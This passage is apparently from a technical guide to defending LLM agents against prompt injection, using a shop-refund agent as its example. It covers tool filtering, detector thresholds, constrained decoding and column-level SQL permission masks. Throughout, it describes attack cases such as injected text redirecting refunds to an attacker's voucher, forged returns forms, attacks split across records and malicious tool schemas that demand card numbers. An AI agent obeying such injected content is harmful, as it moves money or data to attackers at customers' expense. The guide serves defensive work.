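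In a small pilot with GPT-5.2, Shavit found that the agent followed none of 20 injections, even without a defence. The fixed attack text in these benchmarks may therefore be a poor test of a screen's value for a recent frontier model. The *NOMOS* figures are a better guide for a team that runs a small open model.

### Withholding tools

AgentDojo's tool filter gives a language model the user's request and the list of tools, and asks it to choose the tools the task needs. The application removes the others for the rest of the task. If Dana only wants to know where a parcel is, the agent gets `find_orders` but not `issue_refund`, so even a persuasive injection cannot make it call `issue_refund`.

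In the *NOMOS* test, the tool filter prevented far more attacks than the prompt defences did, but it lowered task success without an attack by 20.8 percentage points. It was also the only defence in the table with which the agent completed fewer tasks under attack than it did with no defence. The filter chooses tools once, from the first request, and removes some that turn out to be necessary later.

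The amount by which the filter reduces task success varies widely between tests. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Shi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.79% for the filter in their PromptArmor comparison, but task success under attack was only 18.8%, compared with 64.3% undefended. On AgentDyn, where every task requires the agent to revise its plan while working, the filter reduced task success without an attack from 53.3% to 8.3% for GPT-4o and from 51.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning, so AgentDojo results underestimate how much the filter would reduce task success for an agent with open-ended work.

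One remedy is to withhold only the tools that can do damage. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand into 44 that read the user's own data, 24 that change something or send something out, and one that fetches web pages. The web tool had its own category because the address it requests can carry data to an outsider. Shavit then had GPT-5.2 list the tools each task would need and replayed the old GPT-4o runs against those lists. Refusing every unlisted tool blocked 16.2% of harmless tasks. Always allowing the tools that read the user's own data cut this to 8.8% and left the share of attacks that reached a harmful step at 9.6%.

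That result depends on the assumption that reading is harmless, which is reasonable for an assistant working in its owner's mailbox. In a shop, an attack can succeed through reading alone. If Dana asks for every order on the street, the agent exposes other customers' orders when it repeats the answer. The shop can safely keep offering `find_orders` only if the database limits it to Dana's own orders.

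A shop has an advantage over a general assistant, because it knows how a refund proceeds. Its own code can decide which tools to offer at each point, without asking a model to guess from the first message:

| Point in the conversation | Tools on offer |
|---|---|
| Dana asks a question or has not yet chosen an order | `find_orders` |
| Dana has chosen order 1042, and the shop's records show that it is Dana's and not yet refunded | `find_orders`, `issue_refund` |
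| The payment system has confirmed the refund | `find_orders`, `send_email` |

The shop's records should determine whether a tool is added. If the agent could get `issue_refund` just by requesting it, a prompt injection could trigger that request.

The model might still write a call to a tool that was left out of the prompt, such as `issue_refund`, perhaps because an earlier call to it appears in the conversation. The application must therefore refuse any call to a tool that is not currently offered.

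The shop can narrow the schemas at the same time. Once Dana has chosen the kettle, the schema for `issue_refund` can list "1042" as the only order and `card_on_order` as the only destination. If the shop's code calculates the amount, the schema can omit it. The narrower schema limits the remaining arguments only if the decoder enforces it or the application checks the finished call against it.

### Why the arguments still need checking

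Both kinds of screen run before the call has any arguments, so they can miss an illicit call that follows from an ordinary request. "Please refund order 1043, it arrived broken" contains no injection, and the task needs `issue_refund`, but order 1043 belongs to someone else. The forged returns form contains no injected command either.

Withholding tools leaves the same gap. In the ToolFence tests by Li and colleagues, the tool filter greatly reduced attacks that need an extra tool but was noticeably weaker against within-tool hijacking. Such hijacking is the main worry for a refund agent, because an attacker can redirect a refund by changing only its destination.

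Sometimes the right value cannot be determined from the request. One AgentDojo user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month" without naming an account. The agent has to look up the recipient, and the lookup may return the attacker's account number as well as the right one. A filter based only on the request cannot distinguish between them.

An attacker can also split an attack across several records so that no single record looks like an injection. PromptArmor held attack success on AgentDojo to 0.8% in the ToolFence tests with Qwen3-max, but 60.3% of AgentLAB's attacks got through. Later checks should therefore be as strict with text that has passed a screen as with unscreened text.

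### Setting the threshold and keeping a log

The default threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) note that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of an injection. They add that a detector can rank most attacks above most harmless texts and still be useless for blocking at any threshold the operator could tolerate.

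A better way to set the threshold is to start from an acceptable false-alarm rate. The shop can collect harmless results from its own tools, score them and, for a rate of 1%, set the threshold so that only the most suspicious 1% are flagged. It should then check the rate on a fresh sample, because a threshold fits the data used to choose it better than it fits new data. Both samples need to be large. Liu's AgentDojo set has 339 harmless results, so a 1% rate there depends on about three of them.

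Next, the shop should work out what that rate means for whole tasks. If a fraction *f* of harmless results trigger the detector and a task produces *m* results, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-f)^m,$$

assuming that false alarms are independent. Dana's refund produces three results, so a 1% rate would interrupt about 3% of such refunds. In practice, false alarms can cluster in the same tasks. AgentDojo's tasks average 3.5 results, for which the formula predicts that PIGuard would interrupt 71% of them, and the measured share was 59.8%.

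Real injections are probably rare, so most alarms are likely to be false. Suppose the shop's tools return 10,000 results a day and ten contain an injection. A detector that catches 82% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results would flag about eight injections and 100 harmless results. The shop might accept dropping 100 delivery notes a day, but probably not stopping 100 conversations.

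The shop can use two thresholds for this reason. The application removes text that scores above the higher threshold. It sends text that scores between the two to a slower check or to a person, an option that Akinrele and Gowda also discuss for uncertain cases.

A detector needs a new threshold whenever the format of tool results changes. Sheltron, one of the detectors in Liu's study, accepts a label for the source of each text. Its false-alarm rate on harmless τ-bench results fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when Liu labelled them as tool results instead of "other".

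For each text, the log should record the source and field, the detector's version, the score, the threshold and what the application did. It should also keep the original text where the model cannot read it, so that staff can review false alarms. Later checks can use these records too. For example, the shop can hold a refund for review if a delivery note scored just below the threshold and contains the destination used in `issue_refund`.

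The log should also record the tools and schema offered in each round, and every attempt to call a tool that was not offered. If many of those attempts come from harmless conversations, the shop is withholding the tool too long. Even one attempt just after the agent has read an outside document is a reason to inspect that document.

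## How constrained decoding works and what it does to the model's choices

A narrow schema for `issue_refund` might allow only two destinations, `card_on_order` and `store_credit`. With constrained decoding, no other destination can appear in the call.

### The masking algorithm

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the decoder normally samples one of them. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe how constrained decoding changes this loop:

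1. Take the text generated so far.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, test whether the text plus that token could still become a valid output.
3. Set the probability of every token that fails to zero. The tokens that pass form the mask.
4. Renormalise, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again.
5. Sample the next token, add it to the text and repeat.

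If $w$ is the text so far, $p(t \mid w)$ the model's probability for token $t$, and $M(w)$ the mask, the decoder samples from

$$q(t \mid w) = \frac{p(t \mid w)}{\sum_{u \in M(w)} p(u \mid w)} \quad \text{for } t \in M(w),$$

and $q(t \mid w) = 0$ for every other token.

Step 2 tests whether the text so far can still become a valid tool call. An opening brace passes because a valid call can start with one. Let $L$ be the set of complete valid outputs. A text $w$ is a valid prefix if $ww'$ is in $L$ for some continuation $w'$. Arjmandi (2026), who presents *GRID*, an engine for generating database queries, points out that a decoder that required a complete output at every step would reject every first token. The text has to be in $L$ already only when the decoder chooses the token that ends the output.

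GRID keeps track of the parser's state, which is its position in the grammar and any word it has only partly read. Two texts that leave the parser in the same state allow the same next tokens, so the engine can reuse a mask, and the time per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Parsing the whole text again for each of 100,000 or more tokens would be far too slow, and an engine can't work out every case in advance, because a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens has about 35 trillion three-token sequences.

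Most argument values take several tokens. The model might write `card_on_order` as `card`, `_on` and `_order`, or split it some other way, and the decoder has to accept every split. GRID therefore stores the vocabulary in a trie, a tree in which strings with the same opening letters share a branch. It follows the trie and the grammar together, so if no permitted destination starts with "gi", it discards that whole branch of tokens in one step.

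Some tokens finish one part of the grammar and begin the next. After the text `"order": "104`, a single token might contain `2",`, which adds the last digit, closes the string and starts the move to another argument. Whether the comma is legal depends on what may follow the order number, so a mask saved for "inside an order number" could be wrong in another context. GRID therefore never caches results for tokens that continue past a boundary, and checks them against the full parser state at every step.

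### GRID's table-name example

In Arjmandi's example, an analyst may read three database tables: `employees`, `employees_public` and `orders`. The database also has a `salaries` table, which the analyst may not read. The model has written `select * from emplo`, and the engine must now determine which tokens can come next.

| Candidate token | Resulting text | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `yees` | `employees` | allowed, because it completes a permitted name |
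| `y` | `employ` | allowed, because it can still become a permitted name |
| `yees where` | `employees where` | allowed, after a check that a condition may follow the table name here |
| `yer` | `employer` | excluded, along with every longer token that starts with `yer` |
| end of output | `emplo` | excluded, because the statement still needs its closing semicolon |

One step earlier, after `select * from`, the engine excluded the token `sal` because it could only lead to `salaries`. The engine needs the list of permitted names to do this. `salaries` is a well-formed table name, so both a mask based on the general rule for names and the parser would have accepted it.

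The analyst's grammar also leaves out the commands `insert`, `update` and `delete`, so the model can't begin a statement with any of them, whatever the prompt contains. The same method cannot enforce permissions on individual columns. Arjmandi searched 58 combinations of role, position and forbidden name and found no sequence of tokens that would spell the name.

### Three guarantees and their conditions

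**Soundness** means that every token keeps the text a valid prefix. It requires exact masks and a probability of exactly zero for excluded tokens, because a decoder that only lowers their scores will occasionally pick one. The names must also come from the permitted list, as in the example.

**Completeness** means that the engine never excludes a token that could lead to a valid output, so at least one token is always available and generation can't get stuck. This requires the vocabulary to cover every possible byte, the search of the trie to be exact, and every grammar rule to be able to finish. The grammar must also be able to produce every value on a permitted list. Arjmandi learned that this last condition matters when a test database had a column called `Official_ratings_(millions)`. GRID's grammar did not allow parentheses in column names, so the model could start the name but never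 finish it, and within 100 runs the engine reached a point with no permitted token. A shop could cause the same fault by putting order "1042-B" on its permitted list when the pattern for order numbers allows only four digits.

**Termination** means that the output stops only when it is complete. To guarantee this, GRID needs a length limit and control of the generation loop. When the token budget is nearly used up, GRID itself adds the shortest valid ending. If the serving program only accepts masks from GRID, GRID can't add that ending, and the output may stop before it is complete.

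In one test, all 1,000 outputs from a small Qwen2.5 model parsed, but GRID had written the ending of 706 of them. This is risky for tool calls with side effects because, if GRID completes a half-written refund with the shortest valid ending, that ending could include a destination the model did not generate. GRID's log records why each output stopped, so an application can refuse to execute any call that GRID finished.

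### Speed and accuracy of the engines

Arjmandi timed GRID against two widely used engines, XGrammar and llguidance, on the same grammar for database queries. The times below are for producing one mask with a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens.

| Engine | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 0.007 ms | 0.11 ms | 15.9 ms |
| llguidance | 0.015 ms | 0.38 ms | 1.2 ms |
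| XGrammar | 0.59 ms | 10.0 ms | 31.8 ms |

GRID is usually the fastest, but it is slow when it has no cached mask for the current state. It is slower than the others on JSON Schema, which tool calls normally use. On a sample of 315 schemas, GRID's median time was 0.028 ms, compared with 0.010 ms for each of the others, and its average was 28 times llguidance's.

For a filter, the errors in that sample matter more than the speed. GRID rejected 79 of the schemas at compile time and llguidance rejected 62, which a developer would notice at once. XGrammar compiled all of them, but in 37 cases it accepted data that the schema forbids. GRID did so in 68 cases because it ignores certain limits on values, and llguidance did so in none. A developer who relies on a limit such as `maximum` should test the engine with a value just outside it.

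Constrained decoding adds little time once the engine is warmed up. When vLLM served 32 requests at once, GRID added 1.5% to the time per token. Preparing a schema that was new to the engine took 27 ms, and the first request to use it slowed the other requests by about a third for two thirds of a second. A shop that writes each customer's order number into the schema creates a new schema for almost every refund. If the shop's own code supplies the order number instead, all customers can share one schema.

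### Strict tool calling in hosted services

Developers using a model hosted by OpenAI or Anthropic can turn on constrained decoding by setting `strict: true` on a tool. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the model then always names one of the available tools, and the arguments always match the schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that a 2024 model with the feature scored 100% on OpenAI's tests of complex schemas, while an older model without it scored less than 40%. Part of that gain came from training the newer model to understand schemas.

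OpenAI and Anthropic both support only part of JSON Schema, and the differences matter for refunds. The table draws on OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*.

| Limit on an argument | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| List of values (`enum`) | enforced, up to 1,000 values per schema | enforced, except for capitalisation |
| Text pattern (`pattern`) | enforced | enforced if the pattern is simple |
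| Range (`minimum`, `maximum`) | enforced | rejected with an error |
| Arguments not in the schema | excluded | excluded |

OpenAI's column does not apply to fine-tuned models, which don't support patterns or ranges. OpenAI's schemas must also mark every argument as required, although they can allow the value `null`.

An error at least shows the developer that the limit is missing. Most helpers in Anthropic's software libraries avoid the error by moving `maximum` from the schema to the argument's description, where the model reads it as advice and the decoder doesn't enforce it. Some helpers check the finished response against the original schema, but a developer has to confirm that theirs does. If the shop already knows the amount, the schema can instead list 60 as the only allowed value, because Anthropic enforces lists of numbers.

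The model might return a listed value with different capitalisation and no warning. In Anthropic's example, the list contains "Conversation topic 3" and the model returns "Conversation Topic 3". Two gift-card codes that differ only in capitalisation would not be safe, but labels such as `card_on_order` probably are, since the change typically affects the first letter after a space.

Google's rules are less clear. Google Cloud's *Function calling reference* lists `enum` and `required` among the fields that describe an argument. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced wider JSON Schema support in structured responses, including `minimum` and `maximum`. However, the documentation of LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, warns that Google's tool definitions accept only a subset of another schema format. One unknown keyword, such as `additionalProperties`,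 makes the whole request fail. Schema Gateway's *Gemini structured output guide*, which promotes a tool for converting schemas, warns instead that Gemini may silently ignore a property it doesn't support. The guide is weaker evidence than Google's own documentation, but a developer can check by prompting the model for a value outside each limit and seeing whether it appears.

Even in strict mode, a response from OpenAI or Anthropic may not match the schema if the model refuses or reaches the token limit. The application should therefore check the stop reason before it reads the arguments, and never repair a truncated refund call and execute it.

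Finally, schemas can hold private data. Anthropic caches compiled schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use and tells customers not to put health information in lists of allowed values. The same caution applies to a shop that lists customers' email addresses in a schema.

### Valid calls with illicit arguments

Strict mode guarantees that the tool exists, no argument is missing and all the types are right. If the schema describes the destination only as a string, a refund to an attacker's account meets all of these guarantees.

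The same gap appears without an attacker. Arjmandi tested a 7-billion-parameter model on the 1,034-question development set of Spider, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. With GRID's mask, every query was grammatical and used only real table and column names, but just 53.7% returned the right result, compared with 52.9% without the mask. A much weaker 0.5-billion-parameter model gained more, rising from 16% to 29% on 100 questions, because many of its errors were syntax errors.

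Maninger and colleagues found larger gains on 395 web requests to services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Constrained decoding eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments. On average, it roughly tripled the share of correct requests when the model wrote the whole request, and more than doubled it when the address was given. A specification can settle many details of a web request, but not the important details of a refund, which are in the shop's records.

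The grammar needs to come from a trusted source, for the same reason a policy does. If an attacker's account is the only value on the list of destinations, the decoder will write it, even if the model gives it a very low probability. When only one continuation is possible, GRID writes it without querying the model.

Third-party tools carry a similar risk. The developer of a malicious delivery tool could add a required argument for the customer's card number, and strict mode would then make the model supply a value. The operator should review third-party schemas before use and load them from a fixed version.

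### How masking changes probabilities

Masking also affects how the model chooses among the permitted values. Suppose the decoder has reached the destination in Dana's refund and the schema allows `card_on_order` and `store_credit`. An injection has made the model favour a third value, `store_voucher_8841`, which the schema forbids. The model's probabilities for the next token are:

- `store`, with a probability of 0.9. After it, the model would write the permitted ending `_credit` only 1% of the time.
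- `card`, with a probability of 0.1. After it, the model always writes `_on_order`.

Both tokens can begin a permitted value, so the mask includes both and leaves their probabilities unchanged. The decoder picks `store` 90% of the time. At the next step, it excludes `_voucher` and has to continue with `_credit`, so 90% of refunds go to store credit. The unconstrained model would have chosen store credit in only 0.9% of cases.

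Compare this with letting the model write freely and keeping only the permitted values. Store credit appears with a probability of $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ and the original card with a probability of $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. Among permitted outputs, the share of store credit is

$$\frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.1} \approx 0.083.$$

Masking therefore gives store credit 90% of the time, whereas choosing among the permitted values in proportion to the probability the model assigns each one would give it about 8% of the time. A decoder that always takes the most probable token would choose store credit every time.

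The general reason is that masking ignores how likely a valid ending is. Let $g(w,t)$ be the probability that the model, writing freely after $w$ and $t$, ends with a valid output. The correct probability of $t$, given that the output is valid, is proportional to

$$p(t \mid w)\, g(w,t).$$

Masking replaces $g$ with 1 whenever any valid ending exists, however unlikely. The resulting error is small if all permitted tokens have similar values of $g$, but large if a high-probability token leads mostly to forbidden outputs, as happens in an injection.

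Discarding invalid outputs and trying again would give the correct probabilities, but it can be slow. In the example, only 10.9% of attempts are valid, so the shop would need about nine attempts per refund. Longer outputs under strict grammars can need far more.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, credits a 2024 paper on grammar-aligned decoding with naming this distortion and offering the first correction. The 2024 method learns from earlier samples which beginnings rarely lead to valid endings, and gradually lowers their probability. Later methods generate several partial outputs in parallel and reweight them, or use the grammar to look ahead before choosing a token. GRID could be combined with these corrections but applies none of them by default.

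When only a few values are permitted, a simpler option is for the shop to choose labels whose first letters differ from each other and from those of values an attacker might suggest. If the labels were `original_card` and `credit_balance`, the constraint would rule out `store_voucher_8841` at the first token, and the choice would then depend on the model's probabilities for `original` and `credit`.

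Diffusion language models need a different algorithm because they fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Dang and Ermon (2026) use two-character numbers to illustrate the problem in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is acceptable in either position, but choosing each position separately can produce "..". Their method represents the constraint as a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a text and accepts or rejects it. The method then samples all the positions together from the texts the automaton accepts. On BFCL-Live, a benchmark of tool calls, this raised the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model from 63.9% to 71.5% and added less than 5% to the running time.

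### When the right answer is to make no call

Sometimes the model should not call any tool, such as when a user asks for legal advice or a request looks fraudulent. Constrained decoding can make it harder for the model to avoid calling one, because a grammar for tool calls may have no way to express "none of these".

Lee tested this with three small open-weight models, Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The test used 200 user queries, each in two versions. In one version, a list of ten tools included a suitable one. The other version listed ten tools of which none was suitable, so the right answer was "None". Lee ran every query in English and Korean under three conditions:

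- The model wrote freely, with up to 256 tokens.
- The model wrote freely, but generation stopped at the end of the first line.
- Generation stopped at the end of the first line, and a grammar allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

All three conditions used the same prompt, which included an instruction to answer "None" if no tool applied. The second condition separates the effect of a short answer from the effect of the grammar. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

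| Model and language | No suitable tool: free | No suitable tool: one line | No suitable tool: grammar | Suitable tool: free | Suitable tool: one line | Suitable tool: grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 16.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 30.5 | 41.0 |
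| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 72.5 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 |

Compared with free writing, the grammar made the models clearly worse at declining in four of the six rows and caused no clear change in the other two. The largest drop was 29.5 percentage points, for the smallest model in English. Accuracy in choosing the right tool improved in every row, by 10 to 63 points. For the 4B model, most of that gain came from stopping after one line, probably because longer answers mentioned several tools and Lee counted those as wrong.

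The smallest model's Korean results show why the middle condition is useful. Stopping after one line lowered its score by 20.0 points on the queries with no suitable tool, and adding the grammar then raised it by 19.5. Comparing only free writing with the grammar condition would have shown just a half-point loss.

The grammar turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals to call a tool, but 545 of these had previously contained no readable answer. None of the 698 were cases where the model had already made the right decision and failed only the scoring rule about word order. Lee concludes that the grammar repairs unreadable output without improving the model's judgement. It also makes the models more likely to name a tool than when they write freely.

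The models Lee tested are small, and the size of the loss may be quite different for a large hosted model. Lee also used plain text prompts, while a deployed agent would normally use a chat format, which could make the distortion worse. In a separate measurement, the models often began a chat answer by repeating the word "tool:", which the grammar did not allow. The grammar removed a median of 85% to 100% of the probability of the first token in the chat format, compared with 27% to 80% for plain prompts. In an exploratory analysis of the main test, the loss rose steeply once the removed share passed about 48%. A grammar should therefore allow the opening words that the model normally uses.

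Lee also reviews related drawbacks. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that asking a model for JSON lowered its accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and that enforcing the format during decoding lowered it by a further 1.6. That paper excluded tool calls, where a grammar restricts which answers the model can give as well as how it writes them. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that a schema meant for the final answer stopped every open-weight model in the test from calling tools, because the grammar excluded the angle bracket that opens a Qwen tool call. Developers who combine tools with a fixed answer format should check that the model can still start a call.

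If a small model's main problem is inventing tool names, renaming the tools may help more. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, asked each model to suggest names for its tools and used the ones it suggested most consistently. This reduced errors with invented names by 80%. It also improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy at recognising when no tool was suitable from 43.6% to 60.6%.

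A grammar for tool calls should always include an explicit way to decline, but some settings remove it. Google Cloud's ANY mode forces the model to make a tool call every time, while AUTO lets it answer in prose. If the shop needs to force a call, it should add a harmless tool such as `refer_to_staff`, with a short reason as its only argument.

The model may also need a way to abandon a call it has started. Once it has written `issue_refund`, a schema whose only destination is `card_on_order` forces it to finish the refund. The schema could allow `null` as a destination, which the application would treat as a request for staff to take over. OpenAI recommends telling the model in the prompt to return empty arguments when the input doesn't fit the task, because otherwise it may invent values to satisfy the schema.

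Lee's grammar included "None", but the models still chose a tool too often. So the shop can't treat a call to `issue_refund` as evidence that the model judged a refund appropriate. It should test its agent on requests that shouldn't get a refund, with strict mode on and off, and count how often the agent declines in each mode.

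## Enforcing a permission policy during decoding

A decoder can prevent a model from writing forbidden commands and table names, as the analyst's grammar in GRID showed. Column permissions and rules that depend on earlier calls are harder to enforce.

### Removing verbs and tables

GRID builds each role's grammar from a grammar for the whole query language. It keeps only the rules that the role needs, then discards any that can no longer lead to a complete statement. It lists the permitted tables by taking all the tables in the database's catalogue and removing those that the role may not read.

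The list has to apply wherever the model can write a name. GRID saves masks for reuse, and a mask saved for "any table name" would allow `salaries`. GRID therefore keeps the masks for names separate from the others and stops with an error if the engine mixes them up. Even so, Arjmandi found in randomised tests that an earlier version could reuse a mask containing one database's names for a different database. An operator who serves several customers from one engine should run similar tests.

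Arjmandi also tried 12 injection prompts, and none produced a forbidden word. This is weak evidence on its own. The exhaustive search for a way to spell a forbidden name is much stronger evidence, because its result does not depend on what a particular model is likely to write.

A grammar like this could limit the shop's `find_orders` to reading the `orders` and `products` tables. But it would not stop a query for the neighbours' orders, because they are in the same table as Dana's.

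### Why columns are harder

An SQL query lists its columns before it names its tables. Suppose a role may read `amount` in the `orders` table but not in `payroll`, and the model has written `select t.amount`. The `t` is an alias, a temporary name that the query defines later:

```sql
select t.amount from orders as t;     -- permitted
select t.amount from payroll as t;    -- forbidden
```

The decoder has to accept or exclude `amount` before the two queries differ. If it accepts the column, the model may write the forbidden query, but excluding the column also blocks the permitted one.

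To accept `t.amount` and exclude `payroll` later, the decoder would have to keep track of every column in the list and match each alias to its table. GRID's masks cannot do this because they come from a context-free grammar, which applies each rule the same way whatever the surrounding text contains and so cannot match arbitrary alias names across a statement. Arjmandi concludes that no left-to-right mask based on a context-free grammar can enforce column permissions for each table. The result applies to ordinary SQL, with its aliases and unqualified column names, and does not cover decoders with more memory or a smaller language.

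GRID checks columns after the model has finished the query. A program works out which table each alias refers to and compares every column with the policy. This check caught all the violations in Arjmandi's test cases. Alternatively, the database can enforce the column restrictions, for example through a view that contains only the permitted columns.

When a query fails the check, GRID can show the model the violations and let it try once more. On Spider's 1,034 questions, this retry raised the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's queries that ran without an error from 91.3% to 94.5%, and the share that returned the right result from 53.7% to 55.2%. Only about 7% of queries needed a second attempt, so queries used an average of five extra tokens. A 0.5-billion-parameter model gained nothing, because it replaced one wrong query with another. Most of the errors were columns attached to the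 wrong table, so the figures show how well a model repairs its own mistakes. They are weaker evidence about requests for forbidden data, where there may be no correct query.

### Four column permissions in PCC-SQL

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) describes PCC-SQL, a decoder that restricts the SQL a model can write. PCC-SQL stores every column together with its table, as in `orders.amount`. The table's name comes first, so the decoder can look up the permission before the query reaches `from`. Such a decoder also has to control aliases, because if the model could write `from payroll as orders`, then `orders.amount` would refer to the `amount` column in `payroll`.

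PCC-SQL also tracks scope, the tables that a column may refer to at a given point. A nested query can use the tables in its own `from` clause and in those of the queries around it. If a column's table turns out not to be in scope, PCC-SQL refuses the request.

The restricted language leaves out set operations such as `union`, named temporary results, window functions and `case` expressions. About 92% of the reference queries in the two main benchmarks fit within it. PCC-SQL refuses model output outside this language, so the other 8% of questions need a differently written query or another way to access the database.

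The policy gives each column one of four permissions, which depend on how the query uses the column:

| Permission | Output, grouping or sorting | Join condition | Filter | Inside `count`, `sum` or `avg` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ConditionOnly | no | yes | yes | no |
| AggregateOnly | no | no | no | yes |
| Hidden | no | no | no | no |

Let $P(c)$ be the permission of column $c$, and let $\rho$ be the use that the text so far implies. At each point where a column name can start, the decoder allows only

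$$\{c \in \text{Scope} : P(c) \text{ permits use } \rho\}.$$

Suppose a user asks for everyone's salary and `employees.salary` is marked AggregateOnly. Right after `select`, the mask excludes the column. After `select avg(`, it allows the column, so the model can still query the average. A policy that could only show or hide the whole column would have to either refuse this query or expose individual salaries. If no column is permitted at the current position, the decoder discards the query and returns a refusal.

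This protects the column only in the sense that the policy defines. If names are public, the following query obeys every rule:

```sql
select avg(employees.salary) from employees
where employees.name = 'Kim Lee';
```

A query that averages a single salary reveals that salary. Miyamoto and colleagues do not claim to prevent this kind of disclosure. In their results, "leakage" means that a query uses a column in a forbidden position.

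### Masking compared with checking afterwards

Miyamoto and colleagues tested PCC-SQL on three benchmarks. Spider-CU has Spider's 1,034 questions, and BIRD-CU has 1,534 harder ones. In both, software assigned each column one of the four permissions. It hid columns with names like "email" and chose most other permissions based on how the reference queries use the column. Spider-ACL, from earlier work by other researchers, has 19,624 questions, but its columns are only public or hidden.

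The experiment is the most direct comparison available between enforcing a policy during decoding and checking the query afterwards. All the methods used the same model, Qwen 2.5 Coder with 7 billion parameters, and the same prompt containing the policy:

- Prompting relied on the model to obey.
- The verifier asked the same model to judge its finished query, and refused if the answer was no.
- IterGen checked each name as soon as the model had written it, and went back if the name broke the policy.
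- With retries, software checked the finished query and returned a list of violations, up to three times.
- The mask was PCC-SQL.

The table gives results on Spider-CU. Coverage is the share of all requests for which the method produced a permitted query that ran. Execution accuracy is the share of requests for which the method returned the reference result, counting only the 684 requests with a permitted reference query. The refusal column is what remains after subtracting leaks, coverage and failed queries.

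| Method | Leakage | Coverage | Refusals | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 30.66% | 50.1% | 18.0% | 58.8% |
| Verifier | 12.96% | 28.1% | 58.5% | 34.5% |
| IterGen | 2.32% | 55.8% | 39.8% | 59.2% |
| Three retries | 0.39% | 50.2% | 39.4% | 59.1% |
| Mask | 0.00% | 88.7% | 8.1% | 47.2% |

The 0.39% left after three retries is four queries, and ten retries did not remove them. But an application can refuse to run a query that still fails its check, which would stop every violation the check can detect, just as a mask does. The difference between 0.39% and zero is therefore a poor reason to prefer enforcing the policy during decoding.

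The difference in coverage is much larger, but coverage counts any permitted query that runs, even one that answers a different question. With the mask, the model returned a permitted query for 89% of the 684 answerable requests, but only about 53% of those queries gave the reference result. With prompting alone, that share was up to 79%. For this model, irrelevant queries seem to explain a good part of the high coverage, although Miyamoto and colleagues argue that such queries do not explain it. When the mask excludes the column the model would otherwise have used, the model has to choose another, which may have little to do with the question.

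For the other 350 requests, the reference query itself broke the policy. Masking produced a permitted alternative for 88.0% of them, compared with 3.1% for retries. Nobody measured whether these alternatives were useful. A manager who asks for each employee's salary may be glad to get the average but could be misled by an undisclosed substitution, so the application should show which question the query actually answers.

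The results on the other benchmarks were similar. On BIRD-CU, leakage with the same model was 15.12% for prompting, 5.87% for the verifier, 0.20% for retries and zero for the mask. On Spider-ACL, the corresponding figures were 22.43%, 13.53%, 0.19% and zero. The mask's coverage was 78.0% on BIRD-CU and 86.6% on Spider-ACL, more than twice that of retries. Its execution accuracy on BIRD-CU was 11.4%, compared with 17.7% for both prompting and retries.

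The mask can raise accuracy. When prompted, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model refused about 69% of Spider-CU requests. The mask raised its execution accuracy from 33.8% to 48.2%, although IterGen reached 62.4%. The mask also used fewer tokens with the 7-billion-parameter model, at 521 per query, compared with 740 for retries and 990 for the verifier.

Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model that Miyamoto and colleagues could not mask, had the best accuracy. With three retries, it reached 76.9% on Spider-CU and leaked in 0.48% of cases. For an operator who can choose either, a strong hosted model with a strict check on the finished query looks better than a weak model with a mask.

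### Enforcing a policy in a diffusion model

*Only What You've Signed up For* describes CoDA, a method for diffusion language models, which start from noise and refine a whole text over many steps. CoDA intervenes at each step. Suppose the policy allows a refund only to `card_on_order`, and an injection has made the model favour `store_voucher_8841`:

1. The model predicts a probability for every token at every position in the finished text.
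2. CoDA takes the most likely token at each position and reads the result as a draft. It finds the parts that the policy covers, such as the tool's name and the refund's destination.
3. CoDA changes the probabilities in those parts so that only permitted values remain possible. The voucher becomes impossible, while the text elsewhere keeps its original probabilities.
4. The model uses the corrected prediction to produce a slightly less noisy text, and the cycle begins again.

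In step 3, if $\hat{x}$ is the model's prediction and $F$ the set of predictions that the policy permits, CoDA chooses

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{y \in F} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\|\, \hat{x}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single position with a list of permitted tokens, the answer is to remove the forbidden tokens and renormalise the rest, exactly as in left-to-right masking.

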